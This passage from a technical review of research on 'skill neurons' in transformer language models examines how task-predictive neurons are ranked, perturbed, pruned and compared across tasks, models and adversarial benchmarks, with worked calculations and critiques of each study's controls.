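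Part of the gap between the curves could also come from which layers the neurons are in. Ackermann and Ohmer found that the most predictive neurons tend to be in the upper layers, whereas a random order draws evenly from all twelve. Noise near the output may affect the answer differently from noise near the input. A stricter control would pair each skill neuron with a random neuron from the same layer that has similar activations and an output vector of similar length. Wang and colleagues also disturbed neurons in the orders ranked for other tasks. These orders control for layer better than the random order does, since their top neurons presumably lie in similar layers.

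### Neuronal importance

To summarize each pair of curves in one number, Wang and colleagues define the neuronal importance of a source task $s$ to an evaluation task $e$. They disturb neurons in the order of their predictivity for $s$, measure accuracy on $e$, and take the area between this curve and the one for random order:

$$I(s \to e) = \int_0^1 \big[A_{\text{random}}(r) - A_s(r)\big]\,dr$$

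Here $r$ is the share of neurons disturbed, and $A_{\text{random}}(r)$ and $A_s(r)$ are the accuracies on $e$ under the two orders. When $s$ and $e$ are the same task, the number measures how much more the task depends on its own skill neurons than on random ones.

Suppose a two-label task gives these accuracies:

| Share of neurons disturbed | Random order | Predictivity order | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
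| 0% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 25% | 88% | 70% | 18 |
| 50% | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| 75% | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The curves meet at both ends because the order makes no difference when none or all of the neurons are disturbed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area between the curves of 0.25 × (18 + 22 + 13) = 13.25 points, which is the average gap over the whole range. The area weights every part of the range equally, but the left end matters most for a claim about a few neurons.

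When comparing source tasks, Wang and colleagues convert the importances for each evaluation task to z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. If three source tasks have importances of 13.25, 10.25 and 1.25, the z-scores are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. Importances a tenth as large (1.325, 1.025 and 0.125) would give the same z-scores. The z-scores therefore show which source task's neurons matter most to an evaluation task, but not how much they matter.

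### Why an earlier study found no difference

Four years earlier, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had reached the opposite conclusion about image classifiers, finding that units selective for one class were no more important to the network than unselective ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how each study measured selectivity.

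Morcos and colleagues used a "selectivity index". For each unit, they took the class with the highest mean activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the mean activation over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$, and calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The selectivity index can differ greatly from predictivity because it uses only class averages. For example, a neuron's activation might always be within 0.05 of 2.1 on positive reviews and within 0.05 of 1.9 on negative ones. If the classes are balanced, its baseline is 2.0, so it classifies every review correctly, yet its selectivity index is only 0.2/4.0 = 0.05. Another neuron might have an activation of 3 on 2% of positive reviews and 0 on everything else. Its class means are 0.06 and 0, so its index is 1, the highest possible value. But its accuracy is only 51%, because its activation is below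 the baseline on 98% of positive reviews.

Another problem is that the index works best when activations can't be negative, as in Morcos and colleagues' networks, but RoBERTa's activation function can return slightly negative values. The two class means can then have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the denominator. For example, means of 0.011 and −0.010 would give an index of 21 for a neuron that hardly distinguishes the classes.

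Wang and colleagues reran the noise test on RoBERTa-base, starting with the neurons with the highest selectivity index. Disturbing these did no more damage than disturbing random neurons, while disturbing neurons in order of predictivity did significantly more on every task. The choice of measure is therefore enough to produce the disagreement within one model. Settling the matter would also require ranking the units in Morcos and colleagues' image classifiers by predictivity and testing whether the top ones are important there.

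The rerun also rules out the possibility that any systematic ranking would have caused the damage in the original test. The index produces a non-random order too, but disturbing neurons in that order has no special effect.

### Keeping only the top neurons

Extra damage from disturbing skill neurons is evidence that the model relies on them, but it doesn't show that they are sufficient for the task. To test that, one could disable the other neurons and check whether the model still works. Wang and colleagues ran something close to this test when they pruned the model, removing parts of it to make it smaller and faster.

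In the top nine of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers, they kept only the top 2% of skill neurons active and fixed the activation of every other neuron at its baseline. A neuron with a fixed activation adds the same vector to every hidden state, so they could fold all of these contributions into the layer's bias. If $T$ is the set of active neurons and $\bar a_i$ the fixed activation of neuron $i$, the layer becomes

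$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i \in T} a_i V_i + \Big(b_2 + \sum_{i \notin T} \bar a_i V_i\Big)$$

The part in brackets no longer depends on the input, so the weights of the fixed neurons can be deleted. Nine layers contain 27,648 neurons, of which about 550 remain active. Deleting the others removes about 41.6 million parameters, a third of the model, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' report that 66.6% of the parameters remain. On a single CPU, the pruned models ran 1.32 to 1.38 times as fast as the originals.

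| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Pruned model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 2.0 | −2.5 |
| IMDB | 91.6 ± 0.5 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | −4.0 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 ± 0.2 | 69.0 ± 0.9 | −1.0 |
| MNLI | 76.8 ± 1.8 | 70.0 ± 1.1 | −6.8 |
| QNLI | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 81.0 ± 1.0 | −4.7 |
| AG News (two labels) | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | +1.0 |
| DBpedia (two labels) | 99.7 ± 0.1 | 99.0 ± 0.1 | −0.7 |

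The losses are modest for such drastic pruning, and largest on the two inference tasks. On TweetEval, the two best neurons reached only 56.0%, but a model with a few hundred active neurons in its upper layers reaches 69.0%, almost as much as the full model. Oddly, removing a third of the model cut the error rate on AG News from 1.2% to 0.2%.

The experiment only partly tests whether the skill neurons are sufficient. It left attention intact in all twelve layers, along with all 9,216 neurons in the bottom three layers. Wang and colleagues also tuned the prompts on the pruned model, so training could adapt them to whatever was left. Most importantly, they didn't compare the result with a model pruned to a random 2% of neurons. Attention, three complete layers and a newly tuned prompt might achieve much of this accuracy with almost any 550 neurons, so without that comparison one can't tell how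 much of the accuracy is due to the skill neurons.

*SKIP* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of pruning with a different way of choosing neurons. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activation. The product roughly estimates how much the correct answer's probability would fall if the activation were zero. Scoring the neurons takes only twenty training examples. A search then looks for the highest pruning rate that doesn't reduce accuracy too far, and training continues on the smaller model.

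On five tasks, pruned RoBERTa-base models averaged 86.4%, compared with 86.1% for unpruned models tuned in the same way and 91.4% for full fine-tuning. The average pruning rate was about 40%, far below the 98% that Wang and colleagues pruned in nine layers. Yang and colleagues also found that they could prune more from BERT's feedforward layers than from attention without losing accuracy. They conclude that feedforward layers are suitable for maintaining the model's knowledge, but the result could also mean that BERT has more feedforward neurons than these tasks need. Like Wang and colleagues, they report no comparison with pruning neurons at random.

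### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

Researchers working on larger generative models often choose neurons by their estimated effect on the output rather than by predictivity. The most detailed results come from Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. They studied LLaMA 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Baichuan 2 (7 billion). The tasks were recognizing named entities, identifying types of phrase, classifying sentiment and commonsense reasoning, all posed as four-option multiple-choice questions.

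Their score is a version of integrated gradients. It scales a neuron's activation $\hat a_i$ up from zero in $m = 16$ steps and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}(i) = \frac{\hat a_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,\hat a_i\right) \approx F(\hat a_i) - F(0)$$

$F$ is the probability of the correct option, computed over only the four options rather than the whole vocabulary. The score therefore approximates how much setting that neuron to zero would lower $F$. Li and colleagues call a neuron with a positive score good, because it makes the correct answer more likely, and one with a negative score bad.

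A model may also get a question right because it favours a particular answer letter. To guard against this, Li and colleagues present every question three times with the options in different orders and add up the scores. They discard any neuron that ranks among the good ones for some questions and the bad ones for others. They need five questions per task to choose 100 good and 100 bad neurons, and they use 100 questions to test them.

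To impair the model, they suppress good neurons, double the activations of bad ones, or do both, always changing 100 neurons in total. That is about 0.03% of the 352,256 feedforward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2. The table shows this model's relative losses, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 30% would count as a 50% loss. The last column converts the combined loss back into accuracy.

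| Task | Accuracy before | Loss from suppressing good neurons | Loss from the best mix of both | Accuracy after the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 60% | 38.9% | 53.3% | 28% |
| Phrase types | 43% | 30.5% | 35.2% | 28% |
| Sentiment | 56% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 19% |
| Commonsense reasoning | 56% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 28% |
| Average | 54% | 42.1% | 51.4% | 26% |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so disturbing 100 neurons brings the model down to about chance. On commonsense reasoning, disturbing 10 neurons removed 17.2% of the accuracy, 100 removed 50.3% and 500 removed 52.7%. Larger interventions added little because the model was already close to guessing. On sentiment, accuracy fell below chance, so the intervention must have done more than remove the model's ability to tell the options apart. It may have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

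Li and colleagues applied the same treatment to two control groups, 100 random neurons and 100 neurons with especially high activations, and neither change reduced this model's accuracy by more than 1% on any task. The second control shows that suppressing neurons with large activations isn't harmful in itself. Neither control group matches the layer distribution of the selected neurons, which are mostly in the middle and top layers.

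Li and colleagues also ran the intervention in reverse, doubling good neurons and suppressing bad ones. The same model's accuracy rose on average from about 54% to 63%, a relative increase of 16.7%. This is in some ways better evidence than the drops in accuracy, since random interference can easily damage a model but seldom improves one.

Their argument for combining good and bad neurons is weaker. They tried mixes from all good to all bad in steps of 10% and reported the best. The search included both extremes, so the best mix could hardly do worse than good or bad neurons alone, and its advantage doesn't prove that the two groups interact.

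It is also doubtful that the neurons are specific to one task. When Li and colleagues changed 100 neurons that their method selected for more than one task, Baichuan 2 lost 53.0% of its accuracy on average, almost as much as the 54.2% it lost when they changed neurons chosen for each task. For the smaller LLaMA 2, the losses were 38.5% and 51.4%. All four tasks require the model to answer with a letter, and the shared neurons may have more to do with that format than with language skills. When the researchers excluded the shared neurons, the remaining ones mainly affected the task they were chosen for.

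#### Why random neurons do so little

The contrast between selected and random neurons may partly arise because the effects of random neurons cancel out. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured the effects of individual neurons in seven models, from BERT-base to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They raised or lowered the activation of one random neuron at a time on factual prompts, such as one asking for the capital of Japan, and recorded the probability of the correct word.

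With shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the probability changed almost linearly for 65% to 97% of the neurons, depending on the model. The slope is the neuron's empirical gradient. About half the slopes were positive and half negative, and most neurons had some influence on the output.

Suppose that suppressing any one of 100 neurons changes the probability of the correct answer by the same amount $s$, either up or down. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the total is typically about $\sqrt{100}\,s = 10s$. If the 100 neurons are chosen to act in the same direction, the total is $100s$. The chosen set has ten times the effect, although each neuron in it is no more influential than a random one. Li and colleagues select neurons in this way, by the direction as well as the size of their effect. A fairer control would use random neurons whose scores all have the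 same sign. This objection applies less to Wang and colleagues' noise test, because the noise pushes each neuron up or down at random.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga also cast doubt on whether there is a single correct set of skill neurons. They trained simple classifiers for 22 tasks, using the neurons' estimated slopes for each possible answer instead of their activations. To see how much the choice of neurons matters, they ranked all the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by how consistently they indicated the correct answer, divided the ranking into groups of 64, and built a classifier from each group. On the six tasks they examined, accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than random guessing.

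This is evidence about prediction, since the classifiers read the neurons without changing them. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga say they have not explored adjusting neurons to control a whole skill. But because thousands of other groups carry some of the same information, it is harder to conclude from an intervention on one group that the skill is located there.

Another problem is that suppression and doubling can produce activations that never occur in normal use. If a neuron has an activation of about 5 on every input, later layers may depend on that constant contribution, so setting it to zero could damage the model even though the neuron carries no information about the question. Replacing the activation with its mean, as in Wang and colleagues' pruning experiment, removes the information and keeps the constant part. The noise test can also push activations below about −0.17, the lowest value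 RoBERTa's activation function returns.

### Attention heads as an alternative

All of these experiments look for skills in feedforward neurons, but a model also has attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention layer. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that some abilities depend heavily on very few of these heads.

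Bair and colleagues set the outputs of five selected heads, out of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, to zero. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points from about 78%, while average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point. Setting five random heads to zero lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with their means still lowered it by 36.3 points, so the unnaturalness of zero outputs can explain only a small part of the original drop.

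Intervening on the same five heads also lowered accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. Two of the heads, in layers 15 and 16, account for most of the accuracy loss on GSM8K. Earlier research on the same model found that one of these two tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. This suggests what the heads normally do, which an intervention alone can't show.

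Other abilities were less concentrated. Removing five heads chosen for programming lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a coding test by 11.7 points, though the drop reached 49.0 points in a small Qwen model.

A few heads were important for almost every task. Setting one head in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B to zero lowered its scores by 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. The model began repeating sentences from its own reasoning and, on one coding test, returned the same function for every problem. If the test had measured only mathematics, this head would have looked like the most important mathematical component in the model. Bair and colleagues exclude such heads from their task-specific sets. In their smaller Llama models, they also found heads that matter for multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. This makes it more plausible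 that Li and colleagues' shared neurons also reflect the format.

The five heads are not sufficient for mathematics. The model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others.

Their way of finding the heads could also be useful for neurons. Testing each head separately and repeating the search five times takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues instead set a random 2% of heads to zero, measured accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems, and repeated this with 100 different selections. They then estimated each head's effect by solving

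$$\min_{\beta_0,\,x}\; \frac{1}{2M}\,\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1$$

Here $M$ is the number of evaluations, $y$ lists the accuracies, and $\Phi$ records which heads were off in each evaluation. $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with all heads on, and $x$ contains the estimated effect of removing each head. The last term penalizes non-zero effects, so the solution attributes the changes in accuracy to as few heads as possible. Removing the heads found with 100 evaluations lowered the model's GSM8K score by 48.4 points, and removing those found with 5,120 lowered it by 55.4.

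The estimates are noisy because each head is turned off in only about two of the 100 evaluations. On average, the method recovered only a third of the five heads that ranked highest when tested individually. Disabling either of two sets of five heads can thus do similar damage even if the sets share few heads, as long as both include the one or two that matter most.

Bair and colleagues describe abilities as localized in heads "rather than individual neurons", but they disturb only heads. Five heads are also 0.5% of the model's heads, a much larger share than Li and colleagues' 0.03% of neurons. The results show that heads can be critical to a skill, but not whether some feedforward neurons are just as critical.

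One could try the same method on RoBERTa-base's neurons. In theory, the number of evaluations needed to find $k$ important units among $N$ grows roughly as $k \log(N/k)$, so finding five important units among 36,864 neurons would take only about two-thirds more evaluations than finding five among 1,024 heads. But the method works only if a few units account for most of the effect. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga found many interchangeable groups, which suggests that feedforward neurons may not meet that condition.

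## Comparison across tasks, models and adversarial text

A neuron that predicts SST-2's labels might be useful for SST-2 alone, for sentiment in any text, or for reading English in general. Distinguishing these possibilities requires comparing neurons across tasks, because disturbing the neuron on SST-2 alone would lower accuracy in every case.

### Do similar tasks share skill neurons?

In each of RoBERTa-base's twelve layers, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons by predictivity for each of the seven tasks and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks. Averaged over the layers, the correlations were clearly higher between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types. Neurons that rank high for SST-2 therefore tend to rank high for IMDB and TweetEval, but less so for MNLI or AG News.

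SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, so neurons that predict the labels of both might respond to sentiment or to the way people write about films. TweetEval is a better test of whether they respond to sentiment because its texts are not reviews. AG News and DBpedia are nearly the same task in the reduced form that Wang and colleagues used, so agreement between them is unsurprising.

The result is more convincing because all five binary tasks used the same label words, "Negative" and "Positive", even for deciding whether an encyclopedia entry describes a company or an athlete. A neuron that merely helped to produce the word "Positive" should have ranked high for all five tasks. Many such neurons would have raised the correlations between different types of task, but those correlations were low.

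The rankings also became more task-specific from the bottom layer to the top. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that lower layers contain neurons for general skills, such as recognizing parts of speech, and upper layers contain neurons for particular kinds of task. But rankings in the lower layers could also be similar across tasks simply because some neurons' activations at the soft prompt positions hardly vary with the input. Those neurons would rank low for every task.

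Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons that similar tasks share. For every pair of tasks, they measured neuronal importance, which is how much more performance on one task drops when neurons are disturbed in the other task's order instead of a random order. Neurons from tasks of the same type mattered most. On TweetEval, for example, accuracy fell much further when they disturbed neurons in the order for SST-2 or IMDB than in the order for an inference or topic task. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because it tests what the model relies on, and because the neurons were ranked on film reviews but tested on tweets. However, the full matrix contains only z-scores, so it doesn't show the size of the effects.

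Wang and colleagues call the neurons task-specific, but "type-specific" would be more accurate if neurons found with film reviews also matter for tweets. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reaches a compatible conclusion, that most neurons specialize mainly in one function and that neurons with the same function form groups. Some neurons may also specialize in language in general. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that located language-selective neurons and showed that language tasks depend on them, but had mixed results extending the approach to reasoning.

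### Predicting whether a prompt will transfer

If tasks of the same type use the same neurons, a soft prompt tuned for one should also work for another. Su, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) by taking prompts tuned for 17 tasks of six types and reusing each one unchanged on the other tasks. The prompts generally worked well on tasks of the same type but often did no better than random prompts on tasks of other types.

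To explain the differences, they measured how far two prompts activate the same neurons. They ran the model on each prompt with no text after it and looked at the position where the model gives its answer, which in RoBERTa is the mask. Each neuron in the top three layers counted as 1 if its activation was positive and 0 otherwise. The overlap is the cosine similarity between the two lists. For lists of zeros and ones, this simplifies to

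$$\mathrm{ON}(P, Q) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of neurons that the prompts $P$ and $Q$ activate. If one prompt activates 400 neurons, the other activates 100, and 80 are in both sets, the overlap is $80/\sqrt{40{,}000} = 0.4$.

In RoBERTa-large, the average overlap in activated neurons was 39.4% for two prompts tuned separately on the same task and 21.4% for prompts tuned on different tasks. The rank correlation between overlap and transfer was 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the best measure based on the prompt vectors themselves. In the 11-billion-parameter T5, the correlation was only 0.37. Su and colleagues suspect that larger models have more redundant neurons, so two prompts can do the same thing through different neurons. Counting only the neurons that three prompts for the same task all activated raised T5's correlation to 0.46.

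Wang and colleagues applied the overlap measure to their seven tasks and found an average correlation with transfer of 0.53. When they counted only the top 20% of skill neurons for the target task, the correlation rose to 0.71. A random 20% of neurons would presumably have left it near 0.53, so the improvement probably comes from which neurons they chose. The improvement also links two different measurements, since predictivity depends on how a neuron's activation changes with the input, while overlap depends on whether the neuron is active when there is no input.

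However, the improvement is only modest evidence. Each correlation covers at most seven source tasks, and an indicator can do well just by ranking tasks of the same type first. Neurons chosen by another criterion, such as how much their activations vary with the input, might have worked equally well.

### The same search in RoBERTa and T5

Ackermann and Ohmer found skill neurons in both RoBERTa-base and the encoder of T5-base, and compared them across tasks. They used eight binary datasets: three of film reviews, two for paraphrase detection, two for ethical judgement, and QNLI. For each dataset, they used one prompt published by Su and colleagues and tuned four more.

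In both models, the rankings again agreed within task types but not between them. The replication left out RTE, a second inference dataset, because accuracy on it was only 55% to 60%. QNLI was then the only inference dataset, so the replication can't show whether inference tasks share neurons.

To test whether the models use these neurons, Ackermann and Ohmer suppressed the top 1% to 15% and compared the drop in performance with the drop from suppressing the same number of random neurons. They set activations to zero instead of adding noise because T5's activations are much larger than RoBERTa's, so the same noise would change them by a much smaller percentage. Suppressing skill neurons reduced performance more than suppressing random ones for both models on every dataset.

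However, suppression is a less fair way to compare skill neurons with random neurons in T5. T5's activation function returns zero for any negative input. Many of its neurons are inactive at any time, and setting an inactive neuron to zero changes nothing. Ackermann and Ohmer give this as the likely reason that suppressing random neurons hardly affected T5. A skill neuron must be active on some inputs to predict anything, so equally active random neurons would be a fairer control.

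### Adversarial text

Ackermann and Ohmer mainly wanted to know whether the models still use their skill neurons on text altered to mislead them. They took their examples from *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE, 2021), a benchmark that modifies examples from standard datasets with, for instance, typos, synonyms or distracting sentences. They reused the prompts tuned on the original datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent over five prompts. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

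| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, original | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 87.1 ± 0.2 | 37.2 ± 4.1 | 88.7 ± 1.1 | 59.2 ± 8.0 |
| QNLI | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 45.1 ± 3.5 | 92.4 ± 0.2 | 60.1 ± 3.1 |
| SST-2 | 98.7 ± 2.6 | 45.3 ± 4.5 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 45.4 ± 3.3 |

RoBERTa's 98.7% on the original SST-2 is suspiciously high, since full fine-tuning of the same model reached only 94.2% in the BitFit experiments. On adversarial text, T5 clearly withstood the attacks to some degree only on QNLI, one of three datasets. Ackermann and Ohmer also describe it as better than chance on QQP, but 59% of the adversarial QQP examples have the same label, so a classifier that always gave that label would do as well as T5.

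#### Neurons that outscore the model

On the adversarial datasets, almost every neuron's predictivity was higher than the model's accuracy. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that some neurons may predict the labels without encoding the relevant skill, or that the model may not rely on them when it answers.

Both are possible, but the scoring method could produce the same result. Predictivity can't fall below 50%, and RoBERTa scored under 50% on all three datasets, so its neurons were bound to outscore it. Ackermann and Ohmer checked that the result also holds for neuron accuracy, which has no such floor. But choosing the best of 100 prompt tokens would inflate accuracy too, especially on datasets this small. On 150 examples, a useless neuron's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 4.1 percentage points, so the best of 100 independent tokens would average about 60%, as high as T5's best adversarial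 score. This would also explain why nearly all neurons, not only the best ones, beat the model. The model may well leave predictive neurons unused, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

#### Do robust models keep using their skill neurons?

Ackermann and Ohmer compared each neuron's predictivity on the original and adversarial versions of a dataset. The rank correlations were between 0.57 and 0.84 in T5 and between −0.01 and 0.07 in RoBERTa.

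Ackermann and Ohmer also suppressed the skill neurons found on one version of a dataset and tested the model on the other. T5's accuracy fell further than when they suppressed random neurons, in both directions. For RoBERTa, suppressing the skill neurons did no more harm than suppressing random ones, and sometimes did less. They propose that T5 may be more robust because it uses some of the same skill neurons on both versions, and that attacks may succeed by altering the activations of neurons the model depends on.

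One rival explanation is how the attacks were built. *Adversarial GLUE* built its examples to fool models based on BERT and RoBERTa, and Ackermann and Ohmer think this is probably why T5 did better. *Adversarial GLUE* acknowledges the concern that such a benchmark may favour models that make different mistakes, and responds that the selected examples also fool other architectures. The comparison is still uneven, because attacks designed to defeat RoBERTa may disturb its activations more than T5's, which would lower both its accuracy and its correlations. Repeating the experiment with attacks built against T5 would show whether the pattern reverses.

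T5's inactive neurons are another possible cause. Suppose that a share $q$ of a layer's neurons is always inactive and therefore ties for last place in both rankings, and that the two rankings of the remaining neurons are completely unrelated. Spearman's correlation is then

$$\rho = \frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2}$$

This gives 0.57 if a quarter of the neurons are inactive and 0.84 if 48% are. Inactive neurons alone could therefore produce the whole range that Ackermann and Ohmer found in T5, although they don't report how many neurons are inactive throughout.

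They were aware of the problem and converted each model's correlations to z-scores. The correlations between original and adversarial datasets still stood out in T5, so inactivity common to all tasks can't be the full explanation. But the two versions of a dataset also share prompts, which different tasks don't. If a prompt leaves certain neurons inactive whatever the text, those neurons will raise the correlation between the two versions of its dataset more than the correlations with other tasks. Calculating the correlations only for neurons active in both conditions would avoid this.

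The SST-2 results are hard to reconcile with the proposed link. T5 did as badly as RoBERTa on the adversarial version (45.4% and 45.3%) even though its rank correlation was at least 0.57, so consistent rankings are evidently not enough to make a model robust.

RoBERTa's near-zero correlations may result from its errors. A neuron whose activation always matched RoBERTa's answer would score about 90% on the original QNLI. On the adversarial version, RoBERTa is right 45% of the time, so the same neuron would score about 55%, which could rank it below many useless neurons that score higher by chance on one of their tokens. The rankings could therefore look unrelated even if RoBERTa relied on exactly the same neurons in both cases.

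The suppression test has a similar weakness. Accuracy that is already below 50% has little room to fall, and making the model's answers more random could raise it. The reverse test, which suppresses "adversarial" skill neurons while RoBERTa processes ordinary text, avoids that problem but depends on a ranking that may be mostly noise.

### Overlap and generalization in larger models

Leng and Xiong (2025), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, asked whether training on one task helps more with another when the two share neurons. They studied Llama 2 and Bloom, both with about 7 billion parameters, on six classification and six text-generation datasets. Instead of predictivity, they scored each neuron by

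$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,a_i\right|$$

where $L$ is the model's loss on the task. Like the score that SKIP uses for pruning, this approximates the effect of suppressing the neuron. They took the top 10% for each task, which in Llama 2 is about 35,000 neurons.

Leng and Xiong suppressed the neurons they had selected for each task, a tenth of the network, in a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all the tasks. Average classification accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.0%, compared with a fall to 84.8% when random neurons were suppressed. In each case, accuracy fell most on the task for which the neurons had been selected. The selected neurons therefore matter, but they are a much larger group than the few neurons that Wang and colleagues found could match their model.

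A second test trained only the selected neurons. Average classification accuracy rose from 53.3% to 83.2%, but training the same number of random neurons raised it only to 54.8%. The poor result for random neurons is surprising because training a random 0.09% of BERT's parameters was enough to reach 78.3% on MNLI in the BitFit experiments. Leng and Xiong's random neurons left Llama 2 at 34.7% on the same task. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared many ways of choosing which parameters to train and found that elaborate selection was at best marginally better than random selection.

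#### How much difference does overlap make?

To study generalization, Leng and Xiong trained the models on three classification or three generation datasets and tested them on others. As they trained more neurons, results on the new tasks usually improved, and the trained neurons overlapped more with those selected for the test tasks. But overlap inevitably grows with the number of neurons selected, reaching 100% when all of them are selected, so Leng and Xiong also varied the overlap while keeping the number of trained neurons fixed. The table gives accuracy for models trained on classification tasks and tested on other classification tasks.

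| Overlap with the test tasks' neurons | 10% of neurons trained | 30% trained | 50% trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.2 | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 |
| 100% | 82.2 | 83.1 | 83.6 |

Accuracy rises with overlap in every column, which supports their conclusion, but the effect is small. Before training, Llama 2 averaged 52.4% on the three test tasks. If the figures in the table are averages over the same tasks, training 10% of the neurons at the lowest overlap added 27.8 points, and raising the overlap to 100% added only 2.0 more. In that case, most of the generalization must have come from something other than overlap.

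Overlap also can't explain the direction of transfer. Training on generation tasks helped with classification, but training on classification tasks barely changed generation scores. At the 30% setting, the overlap was almost the same in both directions, 40.2% and 41.6%. Leng and Xiong suggest that generation is harder because a model has to produce a whole text instead of one label.

Training more neurons did not always improve performance on the training tasks. When Leng and Xiong trained a model on three tasks together, performance on those tasks peaked with 70% of neurons trained for classification and 50% for generation, then declined. When they trained on each task separately, performance kept improving as they trained more neurons. They attribute the decline to interference between tasks, so shared neurons may help a model generalize to new tasks while somewhat reducing its performance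 on the tasks it is learning.

#### Overlap and chance

An overlap figure means little without knowing how much two random sets would share. Leng and Xiong divide the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. For two random sets that each contain a share $p$ of the neurons, this ratio is about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

For sets of 10%, chance overlap is 5.3%. Leng and Xiong reported 20.8% between their classification training and test tasks and 11.8% to 12.9% between classification and generation. However, they first merged the neurons of three tasks on each side. If three 10% selections were independent, the merged set would contain 27% of the neurons, and chance overlap would be 15.7%. The overlap within classification exceeds even that, but the overlap between classification and generation could be chance. (Panigrahi and colleagues look for skills in grafting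 regions, for which the same caution about chance overlap applies.)

Raw overlap figures can be misleading. *SelectInfer* (2026), which aims to run language models efficiently on personal devices, takes the 40% of neurons that are most active on each task. These sets overlap by 24% to 26% between tasks and by 59% to 70% between different samples of the same task. Two random 40% sets would overlap by 25% under Leng and Xiong's measure. If *SelectInfer* uses the same measure, its tasks share no more neurons than expected by chance, although the paper interprets the overlap between tasks as a sign that they reuse some neurons.

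Smaller selections provide a clearer test. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) selects the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two of Google's Gemma models, tasks shared at least 5% of their selected neurons, about ten times the overlap expected from two random selections. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, barely overlapped with those for the other tasks. Some models thus appear to have neurons that matter for many kinds of task, and finding the neurons specific to one task requires removing these shared neurons from its list.

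## Origin: are the neurons there before tuning?

Wang and colleagues argue that skill neurons acquire their skills in pre-training and that prompt tuning only makes them easier to observe. They call this "most likely" in their abstract but treat it as shown in their list of contributions. The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found is a precedent, since it emerged in training without labels.

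Prompt tuning leaves the model's neurons and weights unchanged, so the question is what those neurons did before tuning. The claim that skill neurons exist before tuning has three parts, each of which needs separate evidence. The weakest is that the pre-trained model's activations already contain information about the task labels. A stronger one is that the same neurons carry this information before and after tuning. The strongest is that the pre-trained model already uses those neurons.

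### Searching without a tuned prompt

Wang and colleagues repeated their search with two kinds of untuned prompt, random vectors and hand-written text. As a control, they used random prompts on models with random weights. These models have learned nothing, but the search can still find neurons that weakly separate the labels, partly by chance and partly because even random weights preserve some information about the words.

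The table gives the accuracy of the top neurons in percent. The last column is the share of the tuned prompt's improvement over the random model that a random prompt already achieves.

| Task | Random model | Random prompt | Hand-written prompt | Tuned prompt | Share achieved without tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 91.6 | 65% |
| IMDB | 58.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 92.0 | 55% |
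| TweetEval | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 56.0 | None |
| MNLI | 32.2 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 74.7 | 18% |
| QNLI | 54.3 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 48% |
| AG News (two labels) | 62.7 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 98.9 | 92% |
| DBpedia (two labels) | 60.9 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 97% |

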